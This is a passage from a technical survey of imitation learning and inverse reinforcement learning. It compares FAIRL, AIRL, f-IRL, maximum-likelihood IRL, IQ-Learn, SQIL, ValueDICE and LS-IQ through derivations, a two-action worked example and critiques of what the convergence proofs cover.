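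FAIRL nevertheless trained good policies on four MuJoCo tasks in the 2019 experiments, perhaps because of the shape of its reward. The reward is near zero where the learner goes far more often than the expert, rises to a peak of about 0.37 at h = −1, and becomes negative once h is above zero. A learner far from the expert's states can therefore increase its reward by moving towards them, which the two-action problem is too small to show. Ghasemipour and colleagues similarly describe the learner as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. But if FAIRL does not follow the gradient of forward KL, their experiment separates the effect of KL direction from that of state matching less cleanly than they concluded.

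The exponential also produces extreme rewards. At a logit of 5 the reward is −742, and at 10, where Ghasemipour and colleagues clipped the logits, it is about −220,000. They reported that good settings were harder to find for FAIRL than for AIRL. Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL's reward did much worse than the other three across ten tasks, and that limiting extreme rewards helped it significantly.

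A reward need not come from a divergence at all. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model combine and alter the four formulas in the table. They trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a small arcade-style game and selected those whose policies ended closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. The winner was

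0.5 · sigmoid(h) · (tanh(h) + 1)

which stays between 0 and 1 and gives A 0.491 and B 0.006. On that game its normalised score was 12.5% higher than GAIL's. Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to how it treats poor behaviour. Logits near −2 came from almost random actions, for which GAIL still pays 0.127 per step while the new formula pays almost nothing. On locomotion tasks its mean score was the highest, though AIRL's median was slightly better. The formula matches no f-divergence, so nothing guarantees that its ideal solution is the expert's policy.

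### The cost in practice runs

GAIL needs few demonstrations, but Ho and Ermon acknowledged that it needs about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts did. On Humanoid this came to 1,500 rounds of training, or 75 million state-action pairs. A conference reviewer of their paper called this the approach's major limitation and complained that the discussion obscured it. In a simulator, the interaction takes computing time. On a real robot, 75 million steps at Hopper's 0.008 seconds per step would take about a week of continuous movement, including falls.

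Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning significantly, but it mostly hasn't. When Orsini and colleagues tried it, the policy usually deteriorated quickly at the start of adversarial training, and the overall gain was very small in most environments. The discriminator was still random, so the first updates trained an already good policy on a meaningless reward. Switching to algorithms that reuse old experience reduced environment interaction far more.

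*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a proof. Its bound on the difference between the expert's return and the learner's includes the errors in the initial policy and the initial reward. Cloning reduces the policy error but not the reward error, which matters most in the early rounds.

To fix this, Xu and colleagues take both the initial policy and the initial reward from the clone. For an expert that follows the maximum-entropy model with α = 1, log π_E(a|s) equals the soft Q-value of the action minus the soft value of the state. This is the true reward plus potential shaping, so it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. In the two-action example, log 0.9 and log 0.1 differ by log 9, the same difference that produced an exact match in the unpenalised problem. Xu and colleagues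 prove a better bound for this method than for adversarial imitation without pretraining, and it outperformed existing adversarial methods in their experiments. The proof assumes that the expert follows a maximum-entropy policy exactly, and an expert trained with SAC comes much closer to this than a person does.

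## f-IRL and maximum-likelihood methods learn a reusable reward

GAIL's reward flattens as training succeeds. In the two-action problem, once the learner matches the expert by picking A with probability 0.9, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions, so both get a reward of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A new maximum-entropy policy trained on that final reward would pick A and B equally often, as the first learner did at the start of training.

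Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, contrast this with a stationary reward, which can still lead a new policy to the expert's behaviour. In the two-action problem, any reward that gives A log 9 (about 2.2) more than B would have this effect. People can inspect a stationary reward, add it to the reward for a related task, or use it to train a different robot. A policy is harder to transfer because its actions suit one body and one set of dynamics. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the same concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to their old decisions can't predict the new ones.

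### AIRL builds a reward into the discriminator

AIRL, whose reward log D − log(1 − D) appeared in the previous section, was an early attempt to get a reusable reward out of adversarial training. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of their 2018 paper, also restrict the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp F(s, a) / (exp F(s, a) + π(a|s))

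Here F is a neural network, and π(a|s) is the learner's own probability for the action, which the algorithm looks up. Training alternates between updating D and updating the policy, as in GAIL. Substituting this D into the reward gives F(s, a) − log π(a|s). Over an episode, the expected sum of this reward is the expected total of F plus the policy's entropy at each step, so the policy step is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with F as the reward.

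When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, which requires exp F to equal π. F therefore equals log π_E(a|s), which is −0.105 for A and −2.303 for B. These values differ by log 9, so F still distinguishes the two actions even though D is the same for both.

However, log π_E transfers poorly as a reward to other environments. For a maximum-entropy expert with α = 1, it equals the advantage (the soft Q-value minus the soft value), so it scores an action by where it led under the old dynamics. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a point must go through a gap on the left of a wall to reach a goal, and the gap later moves to the right. An advantage learned before the change still rewards going left.

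Cao and colleagues describe exactly how much freedom is left. For a maximum-entropy expert with policy π_E, the rewards that explain its behaviour are all those of the form

r(s, a) = α log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers and the policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, leaving one free number per state. AIRL's F is the case where v is zero and α is 1. It is also the starting reward that Xu and colleagues take from a cloned policy. They argue that a shaped reward like this is sufficient for imitation, but transfer to new dynamics requires more.

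Fu and colleagues therefore split F into two networks:

F(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward g depends only on the state, and Φ absorbs the potential shaping. They prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and Φ equals the soft value plus a constant. In the maze, g would then reward being at the goal, however the point got there. They also prove a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to produce the right policy under every possible dynamics.

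The recovery result also requires a condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect every pair of states. A knight on a chessboard violates this condition because every move changes the colour of its square. Adding a reward of 1 for each dark square gives every route from the same start the same extra total, so we cannot tell from the knight's behaviour whether the reward includes that bonus. If a new rule allowed the knight to stay put, a learned reward that wrongly included the bonus would encourage it to stay on a dark square.

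Fu and colleagues say that all their test environments satisfy the condition. Ni and colleagues, whose own recovery theorem relies on it, say the same of theirs. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the MuJoCo tasks satisfy it. Cao and colleagues have since given necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a reward that doesn't depend on the action.

Ni and colleagues also object that AIRL's reward is not stationary during training. For an ideal discriminator,

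F(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

The second term is zero in the two-action problem, which has only one state. On Hopper it changes with the learner's state marginal and is zero only when learner and expert visit the same states equally often. Fu and colleagues' proof that AIRL performs maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the policy is already optimal for F. Ni and colleagues conclude that AIRL may follow a biased objective until the policy is optimal. They also say that only a variant of AIRL with an ordinary discriminator is a reverse-KL method. They could not get AIRL to imitate well on MuJoCo even after extensive tuning.

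### The f-IRL gradient

f-IRL starts with a reward network r_θ(s), where θ stands for its weights. Each θ has a best maximum-entropy policy, and that policy has a state marginal ρ_θ(s), here averaged over the T steps of an episode without discounting. The objective is to choose θ so that the f-divergence between ρ_E(s) and ρ_θ(s) is as small as possible.

The difficulty is that θ affects the divergence only through the policy, so calculating the gradient directly would mean differentiating through an entire reinforcement learning run. Ni and colleagues' main theorem avoids this. Writing u(s) for the ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s), the gradient is

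(1/αT) · cov( Σₜ h_f(u(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) )

where the covariance is over the learner's trajectories and h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u). (This h_f is unrelated to the logit h in the previous section.) The proof has three steps:

1. A maximum-entropy learner follows each trajectory with probability proportional to p(τ) · exp(Σ r_θ(sₜ)/α), where p(τ) comes from the starting state and the dynamics. Changing θ therefore makes a trajectory more likely if it raises that trajectory's total reward by more than the average.
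2. A state's marginal is its average number of visits per trajectory, divided by T. Its gradient is therefore the covariance between the number of visits and the trajectory's summed reward gradient, divided by αT.
3. A small change in ρ_θ(s) changes the divergence at the rate h_f(u(s)). Weighting each state's visits by this rate and adding them up gives the sum of h_f along the trajectory.

For all these divergences, h_f falls as u rises, so trajectories through states the learner visits too rarely have a low total h_f. If increasing a weight in θ raises the reward on those trajectories, the covariance is negative, so gradient descent increases the weight.

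The exponential formula in the first step is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. Gleave and Toyer show that with random dynamics it describes a risk-seeking agent, one that behaves as if it could partly control random outcomes. The formula is close to exact for the MuJoCo tasks, which have deterministic physics and nearly fixed starting states, but it might not be for a robot on slippery ground.

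### The same signal as GAIL, put to a different use

We can apply f-IRL to the two-action problem by treating A and B as states, one of which the learner enters in a one-step episode. The expert enters A with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.5, so the expert-to-learner probability ratios are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

| Divergence | h_f(u) | At A (u = 1.8) | At B (u = 0.2) | −h_f as a reward |
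|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −u | −1.8 | −0.2 | the density ratio |
| Reverse KL | 1 − log u | 0.412 | 2.609 | AIRL's log ratio, minus 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −log(1 + u) | −1.030 | −0.182 | GAIL's reward |

The last row is exactly GAIL's reward with the sign reversed. An ideal discriminator has D = u/(1 + u), so −log(1 − D) = log(1 + u), which is 1.030 for A and 0.182 for B, as before. (The definition of h_f adds a constant log 2, which has no effect on the covariance.)

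GAIL gives these two numbers directly to the policy as rewards, while f-IRL uses them to update a reward that it keeps. If the reward starts at zero, with α = 1 and a step size of 1, the first update raises the reward for A by 0.212 and lowers the reward for B by the same amount. The best maximum-entropy policy for the new reward enters A with probability 0.60. Later updates widen the gap between the two rewards until it reaches log 9, where the learner matches the expert and the covariance is zero. The classifier then outputs 0.5 for both states, as it does in GAIL, but the reward network's output is still log 9 higher for A than for B.

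Ghasemipour and colleagues object to the density ratio because it always averages 1 under the learner. This is not a problem for the forward-KL version, because the covariance depends on how the ratio differs between trajectories.

### How f-IRL runs in practice

Each round of f-IRL has four steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward and collect trajectories.
2. Train a classifier D(s) to separate the expert's states from the learner's, and estimate the ratio as D/(1 − D).
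3. Calculate the covariance from the sampled trajectories.
4. Take one gradient step on the reward network.

In theory, the first step should train the policy to its optimum in every round. In their 2020 experiments, Ni and colleagues instead started each round from the previous round's SAC networks, ran ten more episodes and kept the old data. In practice, f-IRL therefore also alternates between partial updates.

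f-IRL can work without demonstrations if the user specifies a target state density, such as a bell curve around a goal or a uniform distribution for exploration. In this case, a density model of the learner's states replaces the classifier. Reverse KL is convenient here because it requires only the relative density of different states. Any scaling factor adds a constant to h_f, which drops out of the covariance.

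On the benchmark tasks, Ni and colleagues found that the exact gradient gave little guidance when the learner was far from the expert. In the two-action problem, for example, if the learner enters A only 1% of the time, almost all its trajectories are the same, so there is hardly any variation to correlate with the reward. The exact Jensen-Shannon gradient for A's reward is then about 0.04 in size, despite the severe mismatch with the expert.

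f-IRL addresses this by calculating the covariance over a mixture of ten learner and ten expert trajectories, which makes the gradient about 25 times larger in the example. The update is then biased because it no longer follows the gradient of the chosen divergence, although the bias vanishes once the learner matches the expert. The theorem therefore does not fully describe the algorithm that produced the MuJoCo results.

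### Maximum-likelihood IRL

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) poses a two-level problem. The upper level chooses θ to maximise the expert's discounted log-likelihood, which is the average of Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) over expert trajectories. The lower level requires π_θ to be the best maximum-entropy policy for the reward r_θ. This reward may depend on both the state and the action.

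The upper level resembles behaviour cloning, except that θ can change the policy only by changing the reward. Its gradient is surprisingly simple:

E over expert trajectories of Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ − E over learner trajectories of Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ

Gleave and Toyer's derivation explains why. With α = 1, log π_θ(a|s) is the soft Q-value minus the soft value V(s), and the soft Q-value is the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. When these log-probabilities are discounted and summed along an expert trajectory, each next-state value cancels the one subtracted at the following step, leaving the expert's total discounted reward minus V at the starting state. The gradient of that starting value is the reward gradient summed along each of the learner's own trajectories and averaged over them.

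The update therefore raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes, without a classifier. For the two-action problem, the gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for A's reward and −0.4 for B's. f-IRL takes the same steps with forward KL, because the trajectory and the state are the same in a one-step episode. In longer episodes, maximum likelihood matches whole trajectories, while f-IRL matches how often each state occurs.

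The same gradient helps explain f-IRL's biased version. The covariance over an equal mixture is the average of the covariances within the two groups, plus a quarter of the product of the differences between their means. That last term, apart from discounting, points in the maximum-likelihood direction whichever divergence the designer chose, and it dominates when the learner's trajectories are all alike. This may partly explain why Ni and colleagues found maximum-entropy IRL such a strong baseline.

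Maximum-likelihood IRL uses the max-min objective from earlier with a constant ψ. Its policy is optimal for the current reward, so the final reward is by construction one that produces the final policy. In GAIL's idealised form, the discriminator is instead optimal for the current policy, so the reward depends on the policy and changes with it. Ni and colleagues use this distinction to separate methods that recover a reward from those that don't.

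However, the two-level formulation does not by itself improve on cloning. By Cao and colleagues' formula, any policy π that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward log π. If the reward network could represent any function of state and action, using the log of the cloned policy as the reward would give the same likelihood as cloning. A better result from one demonstration must come from limits on the reward network or its training, such as making the reward depend only on the state.

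### What the convergence proofs cover

Zeng and colleagues take one policy step and one reward step per round. This avoids the computationally intensive inner loop of classical IRL, which solves the lower-level policy problem completely before each reward step. They use a smaller reward step size when the planned number of rounds K is larger, so the policy can stay close to the best one for the current reward.

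They prove that the average squared gradient after K rounds falls in proportion to 1/√K, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of ε⁻² rounds. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the likelihood is concave, and any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum. In that case, the problem is the dual of maximising entropy while matching the expert's average features. For a neural-network reward, the result guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. The proof also assumes exact soft Q-values, whereas their MuJoCo experiments estimate these with SAC.

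In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present a single-loop algorithm that works without exact soft Q-values. In each round, it updates a Q-network once, derives the policy from it, samples one expert and one learner trajectory, and updates the reward network once. The two networks have separate step sizes, chosen to let the policy adapt faster than the reward.

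The price is a much slower guarantee, on the order of ε⁻⁸ rounds. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 256, compared with 4 for ε⁻². They also analyse a nested version that makes k + 2 Q-network updates in round k and needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds. Adding up its inner updates again gives ε⁻⁸, so by these bounds the single loop saves no Q-network updates and needs many more reward updates. (The bounds are worst cases, and practical runs may be much faster.)

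Zhang and colleagues prove global optimality for a neural-network reward. Very wide networks behave almost linearly near their random starting weights, which makes the objective nearly concave in θ. The proof assumes two-layer networks with only the first layer trained, a finite set of actions, and regularity conditions on the states the learner visits. One of the remaining error terms shrinks inversely with the fourth root of the network's width, so halving that error takes 16 times as many units.

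The MuJoCo experiments do not meet these conditions. The reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units, the torques are continuous, and SAC trains for ten episodes before each reward step. The scores are evidence that the alternating procedure can work, but the theorem does not explain them.

Zhang and colleagues also say that their algorithm can recover the true reward. But their final bound concerns how well the learned reward explains the demonstrations, so "globally optimal" here means the best fit to the data. Cao and colleagues' formula shows that very different rewards can explain the demonstrations equally well, so the learned reward may not be the true one.

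### Objections to f-IRL

Zeng and colleagues object that f-IRL can learn only rewards that depend on the state alone. This hardly matters on Hopper, because the torque penalty is at most 0.003 per step and the rest of the reward depends on posture and speed, which are part of the state. The restriction would matter more on a task that rewarded saving energy. But according to Fu and colleagues' theorems, it is also what makes transfer possible. Maximum-likelihood IRL lets the designer choose whether the reward also depends on the action, and Zeng and colleagues use a state-only reward when they change the robot's dynamics.

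f-IRL still trains a classifier against the learner, so it may share some of GAIL's problems. A bad classifier does less immediate damage in f-IRL, where it affects one small reward update, than in GAIL, where it determines the policy's entire reward for that round. Density models can replace the classifier, but Ni and colleagues used them only for problems with two-dimensional positions, and density estimation is much harder with Hopper's 11-dimensional observations.

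Maximum-likelihood IRL lowers the reward wherever the current learner goes, even though it has no classifier, so Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compare its alternating updates to those of GANs in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To avoid needing a simulator or real practice, they estimate the reward and the expert's own model of the dynamics together from recorded data. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) also works offline, using a Q-function that gives low values to actions missing from the data. The paper proves that the method converges to a unique solution, under assumptions that make each round shrink the distance between any two candidate rewards.

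More recent methods learn a reward without training it against the policy. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) fits an energy function to the expert's data and uses it as a reward that does not depend on what the policy does. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) study policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise. They prove that, for a maximum-entropy expert, learning to remove the noise also recovers the gradient of the expert's soft Q-function with respect to the action. In their robot-manipulation experiments, the resulting reward trained new policies better than adversarial IRL did. But this gradient contains no information about terms that depend only on the state, so the reward has the same ambiguity as AIRL's unsplit F.

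## IQ-Learn replaces reward and policy with one value function

f-IRL and maximum-likelihood IRL keep a reward after training, but they still train a reward network and a policy that depend on each other. Garg and colleagues argue that modelling the two separately causes much of the difficulty in imitation learning. Their 2021 method, IQ-Learn (short for inverse soft-Q learning), trains a soft Q-function, which determines both the policy and the reward. They put the change at fewer than 15 lines of code on top of soft Q-learning or SAC.

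### Deriving an objective over Q

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and works out Q. IQ-Learn goes the other way. For a policy π, the soft value V^π(s) is the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions. The soft Q-value of an action is its reward plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state, so

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V^π(s′)]

If Q(s, a) is 10, the next state is worth 9 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 1.09. Garg and colleagues call this mapping from Q to r the inverse soft Bellman operator. For a fixed policy, every Q gives exactly one reward and every reward exactly one Q, so the max-min objective can search over Q instead of r. Three further steps remove the policy:

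1. Replace the learner's terms with a starting value. When we put the formula for r into E_π[r] + H(π), the value subtracted at each step cancels the value added at the next. What remains is (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)], where s₀ is the starting state.
2. Find the best policy for a fixed Q. Let π_Q be the policy with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s, a). Then V^π(s) equals log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) minus the KL divergence from π to π_Q in that state. The divergence is zero only when π is π_Q, so π_Q has the highest value in every state at once.
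3. Substitute π_Q, whose value is V*(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

The result is a maximisation over Q alone:

max over Q:  E_E[φ(Q(s, a) − γ E[V*(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V*(s₀)]

Here φ(r) is the reward minus its penalty. The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's actions. The second term keeps Q from rising everywhere, because V* grows with the Q-value of every action, whether or not the expert demonstrated it.

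For the chi-squared divergence, φ(r) = r − r²/(4α). (The earlier table wrote this penalty as αr². The two versions agree at α = 0.5, the value used below.)

Step 2 and the proof that the objective is concave in Q both assume that φ never decreases, but the chi-squared φ peaks at r = 2α and then falls. Garg and colleagues reply that for any fixed policy the best reward satisfies φ′(r) = ρ_π/ρ_E, which is never negative, so the solution lies where φ is rising. Training can still pass through the region where φ falls, and they acknowledge that the objective is less well behaved there.

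### Behaviour cloning plus a penalty

Hopper starts every episode in nearly the same pose, so a direct estimate of E[V*(s₀)] trains Q on very few states. Garg and colleagues found that Q overfitted to them. They use an identity that holds for the occupancy measure μ of any policy:

E_μ[V(s) − γV(s′)] = (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The learner can therefore estimate the value of the initial states from whole trajectories. When the learner can interact with the environment, IQ-Learn draws half its samples from the learner's stored experience and half from the demonstrations. Offline, it uses only the demonstrations.

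Choosing the expert's occupancy measure for μ is revealing. The γV(s′) terms cancel, leaving E_E[Q(s, a) − V*(s)], which is the average of log π_Q(a|s). The chi-squared objective becomes

E_E[log π_Q(a|s)] − (1/4α) E_E[(Q(s, a) − γ E[V*(s′)])²]

The first term is the behaviour cloning objective. So with exact averages, chi-squared IQ-Learn is behaviour cloning plus a penalty on the squared implied reward, and the environment's dynamics enter only through the penalty. Garg and colleagues removed the dynamics by setting γ to 0 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with one demonstration and no practice. Training became unstable and the return decayed, whereas training with γ at 0.99 converged.

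By the same algebra, IQ-Learn's reward equals log π_Q(a|s) + V*(s) − γ E[V*(s′)], which is one member of Cao and colleagues' family of rewards that explain the policy π_Q. For a given policy, the cloning term does not depend on V*, so the penalty alone determines which member is learned. It favours the smallest squared rewards on expert data, whether or not they match the expert's true reward. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the learned reward depends on the dynamics, which limits its use in other environments, but they report that it correlates well with the true reward in the original environment.

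If the ideal objective is so close to behaviour cloning, IQ-Learn's advantage over cloning must come from how it behaves with limited data. In a small test problem, Garg and colleagues gave each method one 100-step demonstration that never entered a state the learner would reach half the time. One action in that state leads back to the expert's path. Behaviour cloning earned 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn, which could practise in the environment, earned 100. On MuJoCo, they also apply the penalty to the learner's own steps, which pulls Q(s, a) towards γV*(s′). An action that leads back to a valuable demonstrated state then gets a high Q-value, even if no demonstration includes that action.

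### The two-action example

Setting γ to 0 makes the reward equal to Q, so we can solve the two-action problem by hand. The expert again picks A with probability 0.9. With entropy weight 1 and α = 0.5, IQ-Learn maximises

0.9(Q_A − Q_A²/2) + 0.1(Q_B − Q_B²/2) − log(exp Q_A + exp Q_B)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 0.9(1 − Q_A) = π(A) and 0.1(1 − Q_B) = π(B). The solution is Q_A ≈ 0.129 and Q_B ≈ −1.160. The policy therefore picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.289), or about 78%, even though the objective used the expert's exact probabilities.

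An exact match requires a gap of log 9 between the two Q-values, and the penalty for that gap is at least 0.217, compared with 0.075 at the solution. The extra 0.142 outweighs the 0.047 that an exact match would add to the average log-likelihood.

Reducing the penalty to a tenth raises the probability of A to about 88%. With the original penalty and the entropy weight of 0.01 that Garg and colleagues used on MuJoCo, the probability is 89.8%, but the reward gap shrinks to 0.022.

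A table in the IQ-Learn paper lists guaranteed convergence to the correct policy as one of the method's advantages. According to the appendix, however, the saddle-point policy stays close to the expert's but may not equal it. The guarantee covers convergence to the solution of the regularised problem, which here is 78%.

### How far the label "non-adversarial" holds

When a task has a small set of discrete actions, IQ-Learn does replace reward and policy with one value function. It computes V* exactly and follows the gradient of a single function.

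Hopper's torques are continuous, so V* involves an integral over all possible torques, which is too hard to compute exactly. IQ-Learn therefore trains a separate policy network, called an actor, to approximate π_Q. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the actor fixed and change Q to raise the objective.
2. Hold Q fixed and use SAC's update to move the actor towards π_Q.

Garg and colleagues prove that, when φ never decreases, the actor's update lowers the same objective that the Q update raises. The two networks are therefore trained adversarially, in alternation, much as in GAIL.

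The two-action example shows that this can matter. Suppose each update runs to completion, starting from a learner that picks each action half the time. The best Q-values for that learner are 0.444 and −4, and the actor then picks A 98.8% of the time. That rate falls to 27% in the next round and eventually alternates between about 25% and 99.9%, never settling at 78%. Small enough steps avoid the cycle, but GAIL also relies on small steps.

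IQ-Learn has an advantage over GAIL, but it depends on the actor tracking the current Q. When the actor equals π_Q, the gradient of the two-player objective with respect to Q is exactly the gradient of the single-function objective, a property GAIL lacks. Training the actor fully for the current Q therefore helps, provided that Q changes slowly. However, Garg and colleagues found that an actor learning rate of a tenth of the Q-network's worked well in complex MuJoCo environments, so the actor may have lagged behind Q.

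SAC's update also helps where φ is decreasing. Suppose φ peaks at 1 and a demonstrated step has an implied reward of 1.5. The objective falls as this reward rises, and the reward rises if the actor performs worse in the next state. An actor trained directly to minimise the objective could therefore learn to act badly in that state, whereas SAC's update still moves the actor towards π_Q. For this reason, Garg and colleagues claim that their actor-critic version converges and that methods with a directly adversarial actor do not.

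### SQIL and ValueDICE

Soft Q imitation learning, or SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), is one of IQ-Learn's two close predecessors. It replaces the learned reward with a fixed reward of 1 for every demonstrated step and 0 for every step the learner collects. It then runs soft Q-learning or SAC on batches containing equal numbers of both kinds of step. Actions that lead back to demonstrated states acquire high Q-values, which encourages the learner to recover from mistakes.

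Reddy and colleagues show that SQIL is nearly behaviour cloning with a penalty on squared implied rewards, averaged over demonstrations and the learner's own steps. The gradients of the two losses differ only by a term for the value of the starting state. SQIL and IQ-Learn thus combine cloning with a reward penalty in much the same way, although their derivations differ.

SQIL's constants hide a moving target. In the two-action problem with γ = 0, if the stored steps come from the current policy, Q for each action settles at

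ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

This is the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator. A learner that matches the expert therefore gets a Q-value of 0.5 for both actions, which pushes it back towards choosing at random. SQIL settles at choosing A about 60% of the time with an entropy weight of 1, and about 89% of the time with a weight of 0.01. Reddy and colleagues noted that the effective reward for copying the expert decays in this way, and recommended stopping once the training loss reaches its minimum. Garg and colleagues criticise SQIL for this, arguing that it has no fixed point to converge to because its reward depends on where a sample came from.

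The other predecessor is ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, designed to reduce the amount of practice. GAIL needs fresh steps from the current policy to train its classifier. Some later versions use old stored steps instead, but they then compare the expert with a mixture of past policies. ValueDICE starts from a formula for reverse KL:

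−KL(ρ_π, ρ_E) = min over x of { log E_E[eˣ] − E_π[x] }

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), up to a constant, which is AIRL's reward with the sign reversed. Kostrikov and colleagues then write x as ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)], the same kind of substitution that IQ-Learn makes for the reward. The learner's average reduces to a starting value, which gives

max over π, min over ν:  log E_E[exp(ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

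The function ν acts as a Q-function for costs, so the policy favors actions with low values of ν. The objective uses only demonstrations and starting states, so in principle training needs no practice in the environment. The objective also has no entropy term, so its solution in the two-action problem matches the expert's 90%.

ValueDICE remains an explicit game, with alternating updates of π and ν. Its objective also takes the logarithm of an average, so small batches give biased estimates of the objective and its gradients. For example, if eˣ is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the log of its average is log 5, about 1.61, but averaging the logs of single samples gives about 1.10. Kostrikov and colleagues found the biased gradients good enough on their benchmarks.

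In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) add that ValueDICE mixes in stored experience when demonstrations are few, which changes the problem it solves. They also say that its substitution relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. Garg and colleagues propose correcting the bias by using φ(r) = −e⁻ʳ in IQ-Learn's objective, which minimises the same divergence without the outer logarithm. This version and the original formula performed similarly on a simulated lunar-landing task, so the bias may have mattered little there.

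### What Arenz and Neumann mean by non-adversarial

Arenz and Neumann had already proposed a non-adversarial version of ValueDICE in 2020. Their reward and penalty, described earlier, form an upper bound on the reverse KL divergence. Each round minimises the bound and then tightens it at the new policy, so even a large policy update brings improvement. Their offline algorithm, O-NAIL, estimates the Q-function for this reward from recorded data and then applies SAC's policy update.

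So a more useful test of the label than counting networks is whether fully optimising the policy in each round still helps. O-NAIL passes in theory, and in Arenz and Neumann's robot simulations it seemed to do best with many policy and discriminator updates per round. They argue that AIRL passes too, because its discriminator contains the policy and so changes with it. But both results assume an ideal discriminator, and a classifier trained on a few demonstrations may be far from ideal.

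### LS-IQ: how IQ-Learn's practice differs from its theory

IQ-Learn's proofs average the penalty over expert data, but its continuous-control experiments also average it over the learner's data because this was more stable. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect of this change.

With the expert-only penalty and α = 0.5, the best reward for a fixed policy is 1 − ρ_π/ρ_E. For a learner that picks B half the time, B earns −4 if the expert picks it 10% of the time, and −49 if the expert picks it 1% of the time. These rewards have no lower limit. An equal mixture of expert and learner data changes the best reward to

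(1/c) · (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. At c = 1 the two rewards become −0.67 and −0.96, and no reward can go outside the range from −1 to 1. The corresponding distance, a chi-squared divergence between the expert and the mixture, is also bounded.

Al-Hafez and colleagues then complete the square and find that the Q update is a regression that pushes the implied reward towards 1 on expert steps and −1 on the learner's steps. In practice, IQ-Learn is therefore close to SQIL, but with rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Al-Hafez and colleagues use this result to identify several faults, and they build LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning) to fix them.

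IQ-Learn's code assigns a value of zero to everything after an episode ends. Under the regression, a learner's step that ends the episode in a fall gets a Q target of −1. A learner that stays upright but never behaves like the expert would accumulate −100 at γ = 0.99, so falling scores better. LS-IQ treats the fall as lasting forever and sets its target to −100. In a toy navigation task with a region that ended the episode, IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently, while the corrected version did. IQ-Learn without the starting-value substitution also did poorly on Hopper and Walker2d, where falls end the episode. Al-Hafez and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the same fault.

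Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so Q-values without the entropy bonus should stay between −100 and 100. To reduce instability, LS-IQ learns the entropy part separately and clips its Q-value targets to that range. It also fixes the target for every demonstrated step at 100 instead of calculating it from the network's estimate of the next state's value.

When the penalty includes the learner's data, the policy can affect the penalty. The best policy for a fixed reward then maximises r + r²/2 plus entropy (for c = 1), so it no longer follows directly from Q. In the two-action example, with the learner at 50%, this reduces the reward gap from 0.95 to 0.77. LS-IQ can learn an extra function to make the correction. Zhou and colleagues build a correction of the same form into their reward before proving their fast rates.

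In ablations that removed or changed one component at a time, the extra functions, which bring the policy update into line with the mathematics, had little effect. The fixed target of 100 significantly improved performance, even though Al-Hafez and colleagues say it biases the objective and they can justify it only intuitively. In their 2023 experiments on MuJoCo tasks and a simulated Atlas humanoid, LS-IQ matched or outperformed IQ-Learn, SQIL and GAIL. Later work continues to adjust the penalty. *RIZE* (2025) starts from the same implicit reward and squared penalty but uses adaptive regularisation.

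### Successor feature matching

IQ-Learn simplifies the max-min problem by solving exactly for the policy. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) solves for the reward instead. It uses Abbeel and Ng's linear rewards and similarly limits the length of the weight vector. The weights that most favour the expert over the learner can then be calculated directly, because they point in the direction of the expert's discounted feature totals minus the learner's.

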